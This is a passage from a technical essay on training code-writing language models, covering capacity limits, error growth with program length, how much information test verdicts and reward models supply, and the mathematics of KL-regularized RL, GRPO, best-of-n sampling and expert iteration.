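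Always taking the most probable output would also recover those 8 points, with no further training, because in this example the more common program is also more likely to be right. That method would have made things worse with the three smallest positive numbers, where the most common solution was faulty. Training also lowers pass@10, the chance that ten samples include the right program. At s = 60% it is 99.8%, but it falls to 60% once the model always writes the month-first version, because ten samples are then no better than one.

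### What a small model leaves out

A small model also fails to learn many things that are in its data, and repeating them may not help. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies and asked them for details such as a person's birthplace. When the biographies made up 10% to 25% of the data, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them. Above 30%, its accuracy began to climb. At 20%, accuracy was still near zero even after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

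Gu and colleagues explain this by treating the model's limited capacity as a knapsack to be packed. Suppose that biographies are a share r of the data and that a given fact accounts for a share f of the biographies. If the model uses one more bit of capacity on such facts, its average loss falls by about r × f. If it uses the bit on web text, the average loss falls by (1 − r) times the resulting fall in the loss on web text. Training minimises the total loss, so the bit goes where it reduces the loss more. In a small model that is the web text, so the model learns none of the facts. But each further bit used on web text reduces the loss by less than the one before, so a large enough model also learns the facts.

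The lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact should therefore fall as a power of the model's size. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, the exponent was about 1.15, so a model twice as large can learn facts about 2.2 times as rare. The theory also correctly predicted that a model can learn more facts when some are removed from its training data. With 1.28 million biographies in the mix, a model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from them, but when the researchers discarded half of the biographies and repeated the others more often, accuracy on the full set rose to 37%.

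Biographies aren't programs, but the function names and argument orders of a little-used library are much the same sort of fact. Gu and colleagues also found a similar jump when models learned a simple calculation, the slope of a line through two points. They expect the jumps to be less visible in real data, where some things are much harder to learn than others. Still, this changes the advice on scarce data, because including a rare pattern in the collection is enough only if the model is large enough for the pattern to be worth learning.

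Agent runs provide a more direct sign that unwanted text competes with wanted text. A record of a run contains both the agent's actions and the computer's responses, such as test logs and file listings. Singhal and colleagues found that a model trained to predict both scored 27.5% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 37.8% when it was trained on the actions alone. They suspect that predicting long, noisy outputs takes up the model's capacity, though they didn't test this against other explanations.

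Greater size clearly does help. Between 12 million and 12 billion parameters, Codex went from 2.0% to 28.8% at pass@1 and from 8.6% to 72.3% at pass@100, all on the same training data. Its loss on unseen code fell by about a quarter with every tenfold increase in size. These gains are gains in imitation, and as the replicated bugs showed, larger models go on repeating programmers' mistakes. (Whether a larger model also gets more out of feedback is a separate matter.)

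### Errors that grow with length

Long programs seem to make all of this worse. If each token has a small chance e of introducing an error that makes the program fail, a program of L tokens avoids such errors with probability (1 − e)^L. *Rationally Linearized MLPs* (2026) replaced parts of a trained model with an approximation that takes less compute. The modified model lost 3% of the original's accuracy on a benchmark with answers of about 1,500 tokens, and 41% on one with answers of about 16,000. These losses fit the formula with roughly two to four such errors per 100,000 tokens, but the benchmarks differ in more than length, so the fit is only suggestive. Codex's success rate fell much more steeply on artificial tasks that chained simple operations on a piece of text, by a factor of two to three with each added operation.

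The formula takes the error rate e as given, but training determines e, and longer examples also give a model more to learn from. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, asked how the two effects balance. They measure error with the squared *Hellinger distance*,

D² = Σ ( √a(y) − √b(y) )²,

which is zero when distributions a and b agree and never exceeds 2. For any reward between 0 and 1, a model's average reward falls short of the true distribution's by at most D.

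Suppose training chooses among N candidate models, one of which matches the data distribution exactly. A known result is that, with 95% probability, next-token prediction on n examples picks a model with D² of at most 2 ln(20N)/n. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the programs, so writing one token at a time doesn't inevitably make errors grow.

The guarantee breaks down when none of the candidates matches the data, which statisticians call *misspecification*. A small model trained on the whole web is surely in this position. A proof by Rohatgi and colleagues contains an example that shows what goes wrong, here with round numbers. All programs are 100 tokens long, and training has to choose between two models:

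- Model A is right on every prompt except a rare kind that makes up 0.1% of the total. On those, it gives each correct token a probability of only one half, so it practically never completes a correct program.
- Model B is right on the rare kind. But on another kind, which makes up 7% of all prompts, it gets the first token wrong one time in five.

Model A fails on 0.1% of prompts and model B on 1.4%, fourteen times as often, so we would prefer A. But A loses one bit on each of 100 tokens for 0.1% of the prompts, an average of 0.1 bits per prompt. B loses 0.32 bits on 7% of the prompts, an average of only 0.02 bits per prompt, so maximum likelihood favors B.

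With programs of 1,000 tokens, A still fails on only 0.1% of prompts, but its average loss is now a full bit. Training would prefer B even if B's weak spot covered 70% of all prompts and it failed on 14% of them. The longer the programs, the more common failures maximum likelihood will accept in order to avoid a rare one. More data wouldn't change the choice, whereas a reward of 1 for each correct program would favour A at any length. (The example is about sampling. If B always took its most probable token, it would make no mistakes at all, a rescue that we can't count on in general.)

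In the worst case, then, next-token prediction chooses a model whose D² is the smallest available among the candidates multiplied by a factor proportional to the length H. Rohatgi and colleagues show that another method keeps this factor constant however long the programs are. It compares the candidates in pairs by the probabilities they give to whole programs, and caps how much any one program can count. But it has to search over pairs of models, which is impractical for any large class.

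They also ask whether a fast method could do as well. For a simplified language model, in which only the weights on a fixed set of features can change, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant factor, or even one that grows more slowly than any fixed power of H. They assume that a cryptographic problem, finding a hidden pattern in noisy yes-or-no answers, is as hard as cryptographers believe.

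In *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since closed much of the wide range that left between H and almost nothing, for models with two possible tokens. They give a fast algorithm whose factor grows only with the square root of H, so for a text of 10,000 tokens it is about 100 rather than 10,000, leaving constants aside. They also prove that no fast algorithm that must return a model from the given class can guarantee slower growth for every number of parameters, unless a large family of problems that computer scientists consider intractable turns out to be easy. It is still unknown whether an algorithm could do better by returning some other kind of model.

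These are worst cases for very simple models, and we can learn little from them about how much error a real code model accumulates. They do show that more data doesn't always fix the problem, since Jiang and colleagues give an example where the factor H appears even with infinite data and perfect optimisation. A larger model helps by shrinking the error that gets multiplied. The limits also apply only to learners that see nothing but example texts. The learner that Rohatgi and colleagues study never observes a reward, so their result doesn't rule out that a model could do better if its own programs were run and graded.

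## What can feedback tell a model that web code cannot?

Welleck rests the case for feedback on two observations. Pretraining data does not explicitly contain much of what we care about, such as whether a program compiles, whether it passes its tests, or whether a particular user prefers it to another program. And developers can find these things out by checking programs that the model has written. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

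1. Most code on the web comes without a record of whether it compiles, passes tests or suits a given user.
2. A model trained on text can learn such facts only as far as the text reveals them.
3. Developers can obtain them by judging the model's own programs.
4. Training on those judgements moves the model distribution p towards the desired distribution q′.

### What the text already reveals

Some web text does record whether code works. A commit titled "fix crash on empty list" marks the old version as faulty. In code reviews, reviewers object to particular lines, and on question-and-answer sites the asker can mark an answer as accepted. Welleck's "explicitly" is therefore a sensible hedge, since it would be too strong to say that web text contains no record of whether code works.

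These signals are patchy, though. A bug-fixing commit covers only a bug that someone noticed, and an accepted answer satisfied one person, who may never have tried it on a list with negative numbers. Most files have no such signal. A word like "fixed" is also just one more cue, so it helps only when the prompt contains it.

Whether a program compiles follows from its text and the rules of the language, and whether it passes a test follows from the program and the test. A reader with unlimited patience could work out both by hand. But no one can work out what a particular user prefers from the program alone. So some of the facts missing from web code were never written down, while others could be worked out with enough computation.

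Language models are often bad at working out what a program will compute. In *CODERL+*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave models a program and an input and asked for the final value of each variable. In one short function, a loop raises a counter from 0 to 3, but the base model answered as if the loop had never run. A computer gets this right in microseconds, so it makes sense to run the program rather than rely on the model to simulate it.

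### Mistakes that no human example shows

Chen and colleagues, who gave the three-smallest-numbers example, point out that pretraining consists only of demonstrations. The model does not learn by trial and error, so it is never penalised for its own buggy programs.

Suppose a model often calls a function `sum_positive`, which Python doesn't have. Hardly any programmer makes this mistake, so the web contains neither the bug nor its correction. Next-token prediction raises the probability of the programs in the data, which leaves less for all others, including both programs with this bug and correct programs that nobody published. Running the programs distinguishes the two, because the call to `sum_positive` raises an error.

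Feedback also concentrates on the mistakes this model makes. If 40% of its samples fail to account for the negatives, 40% of the verdicts concern that mistake. As the model changes, fresh samples expose its new mistakes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes the same advantage for training on preferences, where comparisons of fresh outputs reveal errors that a fixed set of comparisons can miss.

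Training moves the model towards whatever the verifier accepts, which may not be q′. In the toy case, keeping only the samples that pass thorough tests gives exactly the distribution we want. But if the only test were the worked example in the task description, which the faulty solution also passes, the verifier would accept 40 faulty programs for every 30 correct ones. A model that imitated the accepted programs would succeed 43% of the time, up from 30%.

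### An objection from information theory

The same argument applies to writing other than code. There is no compiler for a summary, but people can compare two summaries and say which they prefer. In *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a *reward model* to predict people's choices between summaries of forum posts, then trained a language model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. People preferred these summaries to ones written by humans. Two years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used a similar method to train models to follow instructions in general. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

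On reflection it is odd that this works so well. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point to the *data processing inequality*, a basic result in information theory. If Z depends on X only through Y, then Z can't contain more information about X than Y does:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

A reward model trained on people's comparisons can't contain more information about their preferences than the comparisons do. Sampling new summaries and scoring them adds no human judgement either, since every score comes from that reward model. It would seem better to train the language model on the comparisons directly.

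Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, the detour makes no difference. The usual assumption is that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r is a score and σ turns any number into a probability. Direct training can use the model's own log-probability as the score, r(y) = log p(y), and look for the p that makes the collected comparisons most likely. Call it p̂. The two-stage method first fits r and then looks for the model with the highest average reward plus a bonus for spreading its probability widely. The solution to that second problem is

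p(y) ∝ exp(r(y)).

If the candidate reward models are exactly the functions log p(y), the best-fitting one is log p̂(y). Substituting it into the formula gives p̂, so both methods produce the same model.

In their experiments, the two routes gave different results. They used Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one set of models directly on the human comparisons. For the other set, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, used it to rank 25 new summaries of each post, and trained the language model on the best and worst of them. Both methods used the same training algorithm, and the reward model started from the same checkpoint as the language model. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second method's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The second method also improved models that had already been trained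 directly on the comparisons, with no further human data.

Several explanations come to mind, and Swamy and colleagues tested the obvious ones:

- Direct training might fail to keep the model close to its starting point. But both methods used the same penalty for moving away, and the difference remained.
- The extra samples might make the solution easier to find even though they are redundant, as extra digits make a Sudoku easier. But nearly tripling the number of posts used for sampling hardly helped.
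- Reward models might make better use of varied data. But the second method still improved a directly trained model when all the comparisons came from a single model's summaries.

Such experiments can't exclude that these factors contribute. They do make it unlikely that any of them is the main cause.

### Checking can be easier than producing

Their own answer is that a rule for judging summaries is simpler than a rule for writing them, so a limited number of comparisons is enough to learn the judging rule but not the writing rule. The later training then searches only among models that do well by some simple rule, a much smaller set than all possible models. The comparisons contain the same information either way, but the two-stage method makes better use of it.

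Computer scientists have long suspected that checking a solution is often easier than producing one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that anyone with a checker can build a producer by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the difference between checking and producing is how much searching it takes. The search takes 3.3 attempts on average when the success rate is 30%, and a thousand when it is 0.1%. Whether a cleverer method can always avoid this search is the P versus NP problem.

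If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they asked for two-word summaries, which leave almost nothing to plan, and the two-stage method gained at most about one point. Second, they replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, a score that measures how many words of a summary occur in the same order in a reference summary. To predict that score, a reward model would practically need the reference itself, so judging would be no easier than writing. The two-stage method gained nothing, though a second round of direct training still helped slightly, so the models still had room to improve.

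Both predictions came true, which is good evidence, but neither test isolates the cause. Two-word summaries differ from ordinary ones in more ways than how hard they are to judge. A reward model that can't see the reference is probably a bad one, so training on its scores would be useless under almost any theory. The explanation also predicts that the advantage disappears with enough comparisons, but the experiments had too little data to show this.

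Swamy and colleagues also found that a separate reward model predicted preferences better than a language model whose own log-probabilities served as scores. They took this as a sign that the language model had to learn the harder task of writing. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has since weakened this evidence by proving that a language model can learn to score answers correctly without learning to write them. It can score every right answer above every wrong one while the total probability of right answers grows only by a constant factor. If that factor is 2.7 and the probability started at one in a billion, the model still practically never produces a right answer.

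Razin and colleagues confirmed that a model can learn to check answers it can't produce. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point in a network once. After training, a small model's log-probabilities ranked a real cycle above a false one 99.3% of the time on new networks, slightly better than a separate reward model (98.0%), yet the model never generated a correct cycle. Razin and colleagues think log-probabilities are usually weak scores because of superficial cues in the wording. So part of Swamy and colleagues' reasoning fails.

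Models show a similar pattern with facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts and tested them throughout. The models learned to recognise a correct answer well above chance while they could still almost never supply it. After further training on a changed fact, they gave the new answer when asked for it, but when asked whether an answer was correct, they often accepted both the old and the new one. A model that judged library calls from memory might approve both a function's old name and its new one, whereas running the code would immediately show that the old name no longer works.

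On hard mathematics, the advantage of checking over solving may be modest. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models judge the steps of their own solutions, and their verdicts agreed with human experts on a larger share of steps than the models had got right. A model that approved every step would agree with the experts on exactly the share it got right, so the result shows only that the models flagged more wrong steps than correct ones.

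Producing a correct answer is sometimes easier than checking one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that a producer needs only one right answer, while a checker has to handle every borderline case. For example, most programmers can write a function that sorts a list, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts all lists correctly. Test suites avoid this problem by checking only a few inputs, so they are quick but can miss errors.

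### What a test suite adds

The data processing inequality is a problem for reward models because everything they contain comes from comparisons that the developers already had. A test suite can add information that the model's training data lacks. For example, whoever wrote the test that −5, 1, 2, 3 should give 6 knew how the task was meant to handle negative numbers, and each test result gives the model some of that knowledge. If developers instead train a reward model to predict test results and use its predictions in place of the tests, the same problem applies.

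Running the program also contributes something, because for a learner with limited computing power, the result of a long calculation can be as useful as a new observation. By the standard measure of information, the output adds nothing, since a reader with unlimited computing power could work it out from the program and its input. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this measure is wrong for real learners. Its example is AlphaZero, which learned to play board games better than any human from only the rules and its own games. The usual theories imply that AlphaZero learned next to nothing, because the rules fit into a short program. The model that couldn't follow a loop is also a learner with limited computing power, and the result of running the loop gives it something it couldn't work out itself.

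### How much information a verdict contains

A pass/fail verdict is still a very thin signal. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information in a verdict is at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which peaks at one bit when p is one half. The table splits this up. A rare event is more informative when it happens, but it seldom happens.

| Success rate | Bits from a pass | Bits from a failure | Average bits per verdict |
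|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 1.74 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

The essay *bits per sample* uses this formula to compare verdicts with supervised examples. Its main point, that verdicts contain very little information while the model hardly ever succeeds, holds. But it also concludes that verdicts are more informative than supervised examples once the model succeeds more than half the time. That can't be right when there is a single correct answer, because anyone who knows the answer can work out the verdict on every sample. The mistake is comparing the surprise of one particular outcome with an average over two outcomes.

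Example texts contain far more information than feedback does. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses a figure of about 3 bits per token of training text. At that rate, a 500-token program would contain about 1,500 bits, while the verdict on it would contain at most one. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* calculates that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million attempts. At one bit per attempt, the feedback would total about two thirds of a megabyte.

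Thinking Machines also tested whether a model really has so little to store from such training. They trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so the verdicts contained at most 320,000 bits. Adjusting only an add-on with 3 million parameters worked as well as adjusting all 8 billion of the model's parameters.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that describes itself as speculative, suggests that a few bits of feedback can change a model's behaviour so much because they are about whether a program is the kind we want. Most of the 1,500 bits in an example program concern variable names, comments and layout. In the toy case, suppose we know that exactly one of the three kinds of program is right, but not which. Two verdicts, on programs of two different kinds, are always enough to identify it. This works because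 the model can already write all three. The post acknowledges that verdicts could never teach a model Python from scratch, and it assumes that the reward measures exactly what we want.

Developers can also collect more than one bit per program. Each MBPP task has three tests, and reporting their results separately gives up to three bits. An error message that identifies one line of a 64-line program gives up to six, although the line that crashes isn't always the line with the bug. A written comment can contain even more. One of Chen and colleagues' annotators wrote that the faulty program for summing the three smallest numbers "needs to disregard negatives and 0", which identifies both the mistake and the fix. The annotators' comments averaged 69 words. But a training method that turns a comment or an error message into a reward of 0 discards all of this extra information.

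Jiang and colleagues found a way to use some of the information in a failed program. They had noticed that training on pass/fail results improved a model's ability to work out the final values of a program's variables by only 4%. So when a program failed its tests, they asked the model for those values and rewarded it for the fraction it got right. The table compares this method with ordinary pass/fail training of the same 7-billion-parameter model, with scores in percent.

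| Training | Writing code (average of three benchmarks) | Predicting a function's output |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 57.8 | 60.8 |
| Pass/fail verdicts | 60.9 | 66.0 |
| Pass/fail verdicts and variable values | 63.7 | 85.0 |

The large gain in predicting outputs is unsurprising because the model had practised a very similar task. The gain in writing code is smaller but more interesting, because the additional training used no new problems or human examples, only the results of running programs the model had got wrong.

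## How does training on feedback change the model's probabilities?

As we saw, developers often maximise the average reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the base model p₀. For a single prompt, they look for the distribution p that maximises

J(p) = E[R(y)] − β · KL(p‖p₀),

where the average runs over programs y drawn from p. This problem has an exact solution:

p\*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

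Training multiplies each program's old probability, p₀(y), by exp(R(y)/β), a factor that depends only on the program's reward. Dividing by the constant Z = Σ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) then makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

### Deriving the formula

Writing out the KL divergence puts the reward and the penalty under one sum. (The logarithms are natural ones from here on, so divergences come out in nats. One nat is 1.44 bits.)

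J(p) = Σ p(y) · [ R(y) − β · ln( p(y) / p₀(y) ) ]

Since R(y) equals β · ln exp(R(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(p) = −β · Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / ( p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) ) )

The denominator is Z · p\*(y). Taking Z out of the sum leaves

J(p) = β · ln Z − β · KL(p‖p\*).

The term β · ln Z does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. So J has its only maximum at p\*, and raising J means bringing the model closer to p\*.

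The mathematics comes from control theory. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that for a language model the formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(R/β) as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the formula with a Lagrange multiplier. In this derivation, the reward minus β · ln(p\*/p₀) is the same for every program at the optimum, so shifting a little probability from one program to another gains nothing.

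### The toy case

With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct program by exp(1/β). The table gives the resulting success rates for three base models.

| β | Factor on the odds | From 30% | From 0.1% | From one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 54% | 0.27% | 0.0003% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 76% | 0.73% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 98% | 13% | 0.015% |
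| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.99% | 96% | 2.2% |

For the model that starts with 30% of its probability on right programs, with β = 0.5, the optimum still leaves 24% on wrong programs, in the same 4 to 3 proportion between the two kinds as before. The optimum scores J = 0.54, compared with 0.30 for staying at the base model and 1 − 0.5 × 1.20 = 0.40 for moving entirely onto right programs. Removing the last wrong programs would increase the divergence penalty more than the reward.

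The effect of a given β depends on how often the base model already succeeds. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) calculates that a target of 90% correct requires β = 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. He suggests choosing the target success rate and working out β from it. This is harder for a whole training set because success rates vary from task to task. With β = 0.2, the trained model almost always solves tasks that the base model solved 30% of the time, but still fails most attempts at tasks that started at 0.1%.

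As β shrinks towards zero, p\* approaches the base model restricted to correct programs, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. If one correct program was twice as probable as another under the base model, it is still twice as probable in this limit. For a base model that imitates the web perfectly, the limit is the desired distribution we used to define the target term, so it is the same 1.20 nats (1.74 bits) from the base model.

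When β is exactly zero, however, every distribution that contains only correct programs earns the same reward of 1, whether it keeps all of them or always produces the same one. Korbak and colleagues write that plain reward maximisation "unavoidably" collapses a model onto a few outputs. That's too strong for pass/fail rewards, because a model can earn the maximum reward without collapsing.

Papers define β differently. Chen and colleagues, in their work on training with written comments, make the target proportional to exp(βR), so their β is the inverse of the one here, and a larger value favors high-reward programs more strongly. Their formula also omits p₀. Taken literally, it gives every failing text the same weight, and there are vastly more failing texts than working programs, so a moderate β would put nearly all the probability on gibberish. This does no harm in practice because they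 train only on programs that pass.

### Why zero need not stay zero

If the base model can't produce a program y, p₀(y) is zero, and so is p\*(y), however high the reward. Multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero, and the penalty for producing y would be infinite. Language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so in practice very rare programs stay rare unless β is very small.

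Real training can break this rule because the formula treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts. Suppose a model succeeds 30% of the time at summing the three smallest positive numbers in a list, but only once in a million times at multiplying them. With β = 0.2, the formula raises the second success rate only to 0.015%. But if the model learns from the first task to filter out negative numbers before sorting, it may well do the same in the second, and its success rate there could jump even if none of its attempts at that task were rewarded.

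Shared parameters can also make the model worse, since a habit rewarded on one task may be wrong for another. And they may make p\* impossible to reach, so training ends at some other distribution.

### Policy gradient

To follow the formula directly, we would have to list every possible program. *Policy gradient* methods avoid this by sampling. The average reward is Σ p(y) · R(y), and its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is Σ R(y) · ∇p(y). Since ∇p = p · ∇ln p, this equals

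E[ R(y) · ∇ln p(y) ],

an average over the model's own samples. In practice, the developers take an ordinary next-token training step on each program the model writes, scaled by its reward. The basic version, REINFORCE, dates from 1992.

Most implementations subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each program's reward, so that a below-average program becomes less probable. This makes the gradient estimate less noisy and doesn't bias it as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the sample. They also subtract β · ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) from the reward, which Welleck presents as a single-sample estimate of the KL penalty. The derivation implies that, with this penalty, the policy gradient pushes the model towards p\*.

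How fast it gets there depends on how often the model already succeeds. Consider a model with two outputs, right and wrong, and one adjustable score θ for the right one. The softmax function turns the score into a probability:

p = exp(θ) / (exp(θ) + 1), and so dp/dθ = p(1 − p).

The average reward is p, so the policy gradient is also p(1 − p). The factor p is how often a sample succeeds, and 1 − p is how much one success changes the score. At a success rate of 30% the gradient is 0.21, and at 0.1% it is 0.001. If we follow the gradient in small steps, going from 0.1% to 50% takes about 280 times as long as going from 30% to 50%.

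The gradient also vanishes as p approaches 1, but by then there is little left to learn. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves that the gradient's size is at most a constant times 1 − pₒ, where pₒ is the probability of any one outcome o, including failure. So when a model almost always fails, the gradient is small even if there are more than two possible outputs. Imitating a correct program that someone supplies avoids this slow start, because the gradient of ln p is 1 − p, which is largest when success is rare.

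### Group-based training with GRPO

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 and trained its reasoning model R1 with it. The standard version, as *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) sets it out, works like this:

1. The model writes a group of programs for the same prompt, and the verifier assigns each a reward.
2. Each program gets an *advantage*: its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
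3. Training raises the probability of programs with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. It uses each batch for several steps, and *clipping* removes the incentive to push a probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction.
4. A KL penalty holds the model near a reference model, usually the one from before this training.

If three programs in a group of ten pass, each gets an advantage of 1.53 and each failure gets −0.65. If only one passes, it gets 3 and each failure gets −0.33, so a success has more influence on training when it is rare. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO doesn't need this network because it uses the group's average reward instead.

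Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what the training maximises. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that for pass/fail rewards, REINFORCE maximises the success rate p, GRPO approximately maximises the arcsine of √p, and fine-tuning on the successes approximately maximises ln p. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, express the same differences as weights on each prompt. Applying those weights to the two-output model gives these gradients:

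| Success rate | REINFORCE, p(1 − p) | GRPO, √(p(1 − p)) | Maximising ln p, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.999 |

These figures assume unlimited samples, which makes the last two columns look better than they would in practice. If all the programs in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt gives GRPO no learning signal. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G attempts contains both passes and failures as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate. With 16 attempts, the chance is 99.7% at a success rate of 30%, but only 1.6% at a success rate of 0.1%.

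Tajwar and colleagues propose a compromise that depends on the number of samples. They average the update over the successful samples instead of over all of them, a change of one line in the code. The idea comes from the series

ln p = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k, with k running from 1 upwards.

Here (1 − p)^k is the chance that k samples all fail, so raising ln p means raising the sum of pass@1, half of pass@2, a third of pass@3 and so on. REINFORCE keeps only the pass@1 term. Averaging over the successes among N samples keeps the first N terms. With 16 samples and a success rate of 0.1%, this makes the gradient about 16 times as large as REINFORCE's, while using ln p would make it 1,000 times as large.

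On ImageNet, a standard image classification task where exact maximum likelihood is available for comparison, REINFORCE made hardly any progress from a low initial success rate, even with many samples per image. The new method came close to exact maximum likelihood once it had enough samples.

Davis and Recht doubt that any of these objectives is better in principle. They all have the same optimum for a single prompt, and also for many prompts if the model is flexible enough to solve every one. Davis and Recht seem right about the optimum, but the ImageNet result suggests that how training approaches it can matter a great deal in practice.

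There is little agreement on the other details either. DAPO, a popular variant, drops the KL penalty and allows larger increases than decreases in probability, according to *Clipping Bottleneck* (2026). Some other variants clip whole programs rather than single tokens, and others keep learning from tokens that clipping would exclude. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (2026) calls these variants largely heuristic.

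The KL penalty affects what GRPO converges to. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, with the penalty and under mild assumptions, the success rate settles at a fixed level above the reference model's. Without the penalty, p\* is no longer the target, and which correct programs the model still writes depends on the course of training. In controlled experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty made GRPO's error rise during training when the reward came only at the end. However, those models were trained from scratch, and the penalty kept them close to a recent copy of themselves rather than to a base model.

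### When a rising reward hides a problem

A penalty that ties the model to the base model isn't always enough. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a case where the base model finds the best answer within six attempts on average, yet REINFORCE drives that answer's probability almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising. Recovery can take exponentially many steps. This happens even with exact gradients, so noise isn't the cause.

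Some invented numbers show how it can begin. Suppose one program is right and has a probability of 20%. Another fails a minor test, earns 0.95 and has a probability of 60%. The remaining 20% is spread thinly over many programs that earn nothing. The average reward is 0.77. If each program has its own adjustable score, the policy gradient for that score is the program's probability times the amount by which its reward beats the average:

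- right program: 0.20 × (1 − 0.77) = 0.046
- near miss: 0.60 × (0.95 − 0.77) = 0.108

The near miss gains more only because the model writes it more often. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, the right program's probability falls in this step, even though it has the highest reward.

This can't happen on a single prompt with pure pass/fail rewards, because the average reward is then the probability of a correct program. So the problem comes with partial credit, which developers often add to make success less rare.

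A fixed penalty doesn't help because it has to be weak if the model is to end up far from the base model, and a weak penalty hardly resists until the damage is severe. Huang and colleagues' remedy is to use a stronger penalty but keep resetting the reference to the latest model. The reweighting formula shows why this still gets there. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(R/β) again, so n rounds give

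pₙ(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(nR(y)/β).

Five rounds at β = 0.5 have the same effect as one at β = 0.1, and raise a success rate from 0.1% to 96%. But with repeated rounds, nothing limits the total distance from the base model.

### Sampling many programs and choosing the best

The simplest way to use a verifier is *best-of-n* sampling, which requires no further training. The base model writes n programs, and the user gets one that passes, or an arbitrary one if none does. The success rate is therefore pass@n.

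For pass/fail rewards, drawing n programs and choosing one that passes, if any does, gives exactly the reweighted distribution p\* for some β. This is because both methods favour right programs over wrong ones without changing the proportions within either group. In the toy case, four samples give a 76% chance of a right program, the same as β = 0.5, and twelve give a slightly higher chance than β = 0.2 does. If the chance starts at 0.1%, it takes about 138 samples to match the 13% that β = 0.2 gives.

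The model has to generate those samples for every request, and every new task needs a verifier. Someone asking for a new function often has no tests, unlike the developer, who has them for the training problems. Welleck describes LEVER, a system that replaces the tests with a trained model. LEVER runs each candidate program, and the trained model uses the task, the program and the result to estimate the probability that the program is correct. LEVER multiplies this estimate by the language model's own probability for the program, then adds up the scores of all programs that produced the same result. This is another case of reweighting, with the estimated probability of being correct in place of exp(R/β), and its quality depends on the estimates.

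*Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2025) describes fine-tuning on rewards as a way to do the computation for this sampling once, during training, instead of repeating it each time the model is used. After training, a single sample from the model resembles the best of many.

### Training on the successes

In *expert iteration*, the current model writes many programs for each training task, and the developers fine-tune the model on those that pass, using ordinary maximum likelihood. Then they repeat the process with the new model.

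The programs saved in the first round are the base model's correct samples, so the training target is the limit of p\* as β goes to zero. One round would be enough if the model fitted this target perfectly. Later rounds help because the fit is imperfect and because a better model solves tasks that the previous one did not.

The way developers weight the saved programs affects the training objective. If they keep every program that passes, a task with a 90% success rate supplies nine times as many examples as one with a 10% rate. If they give every solved task the same total weight, they approximately maximise the average of ln p, where p is a task's success rate, as in Davis and Recht's analysis.

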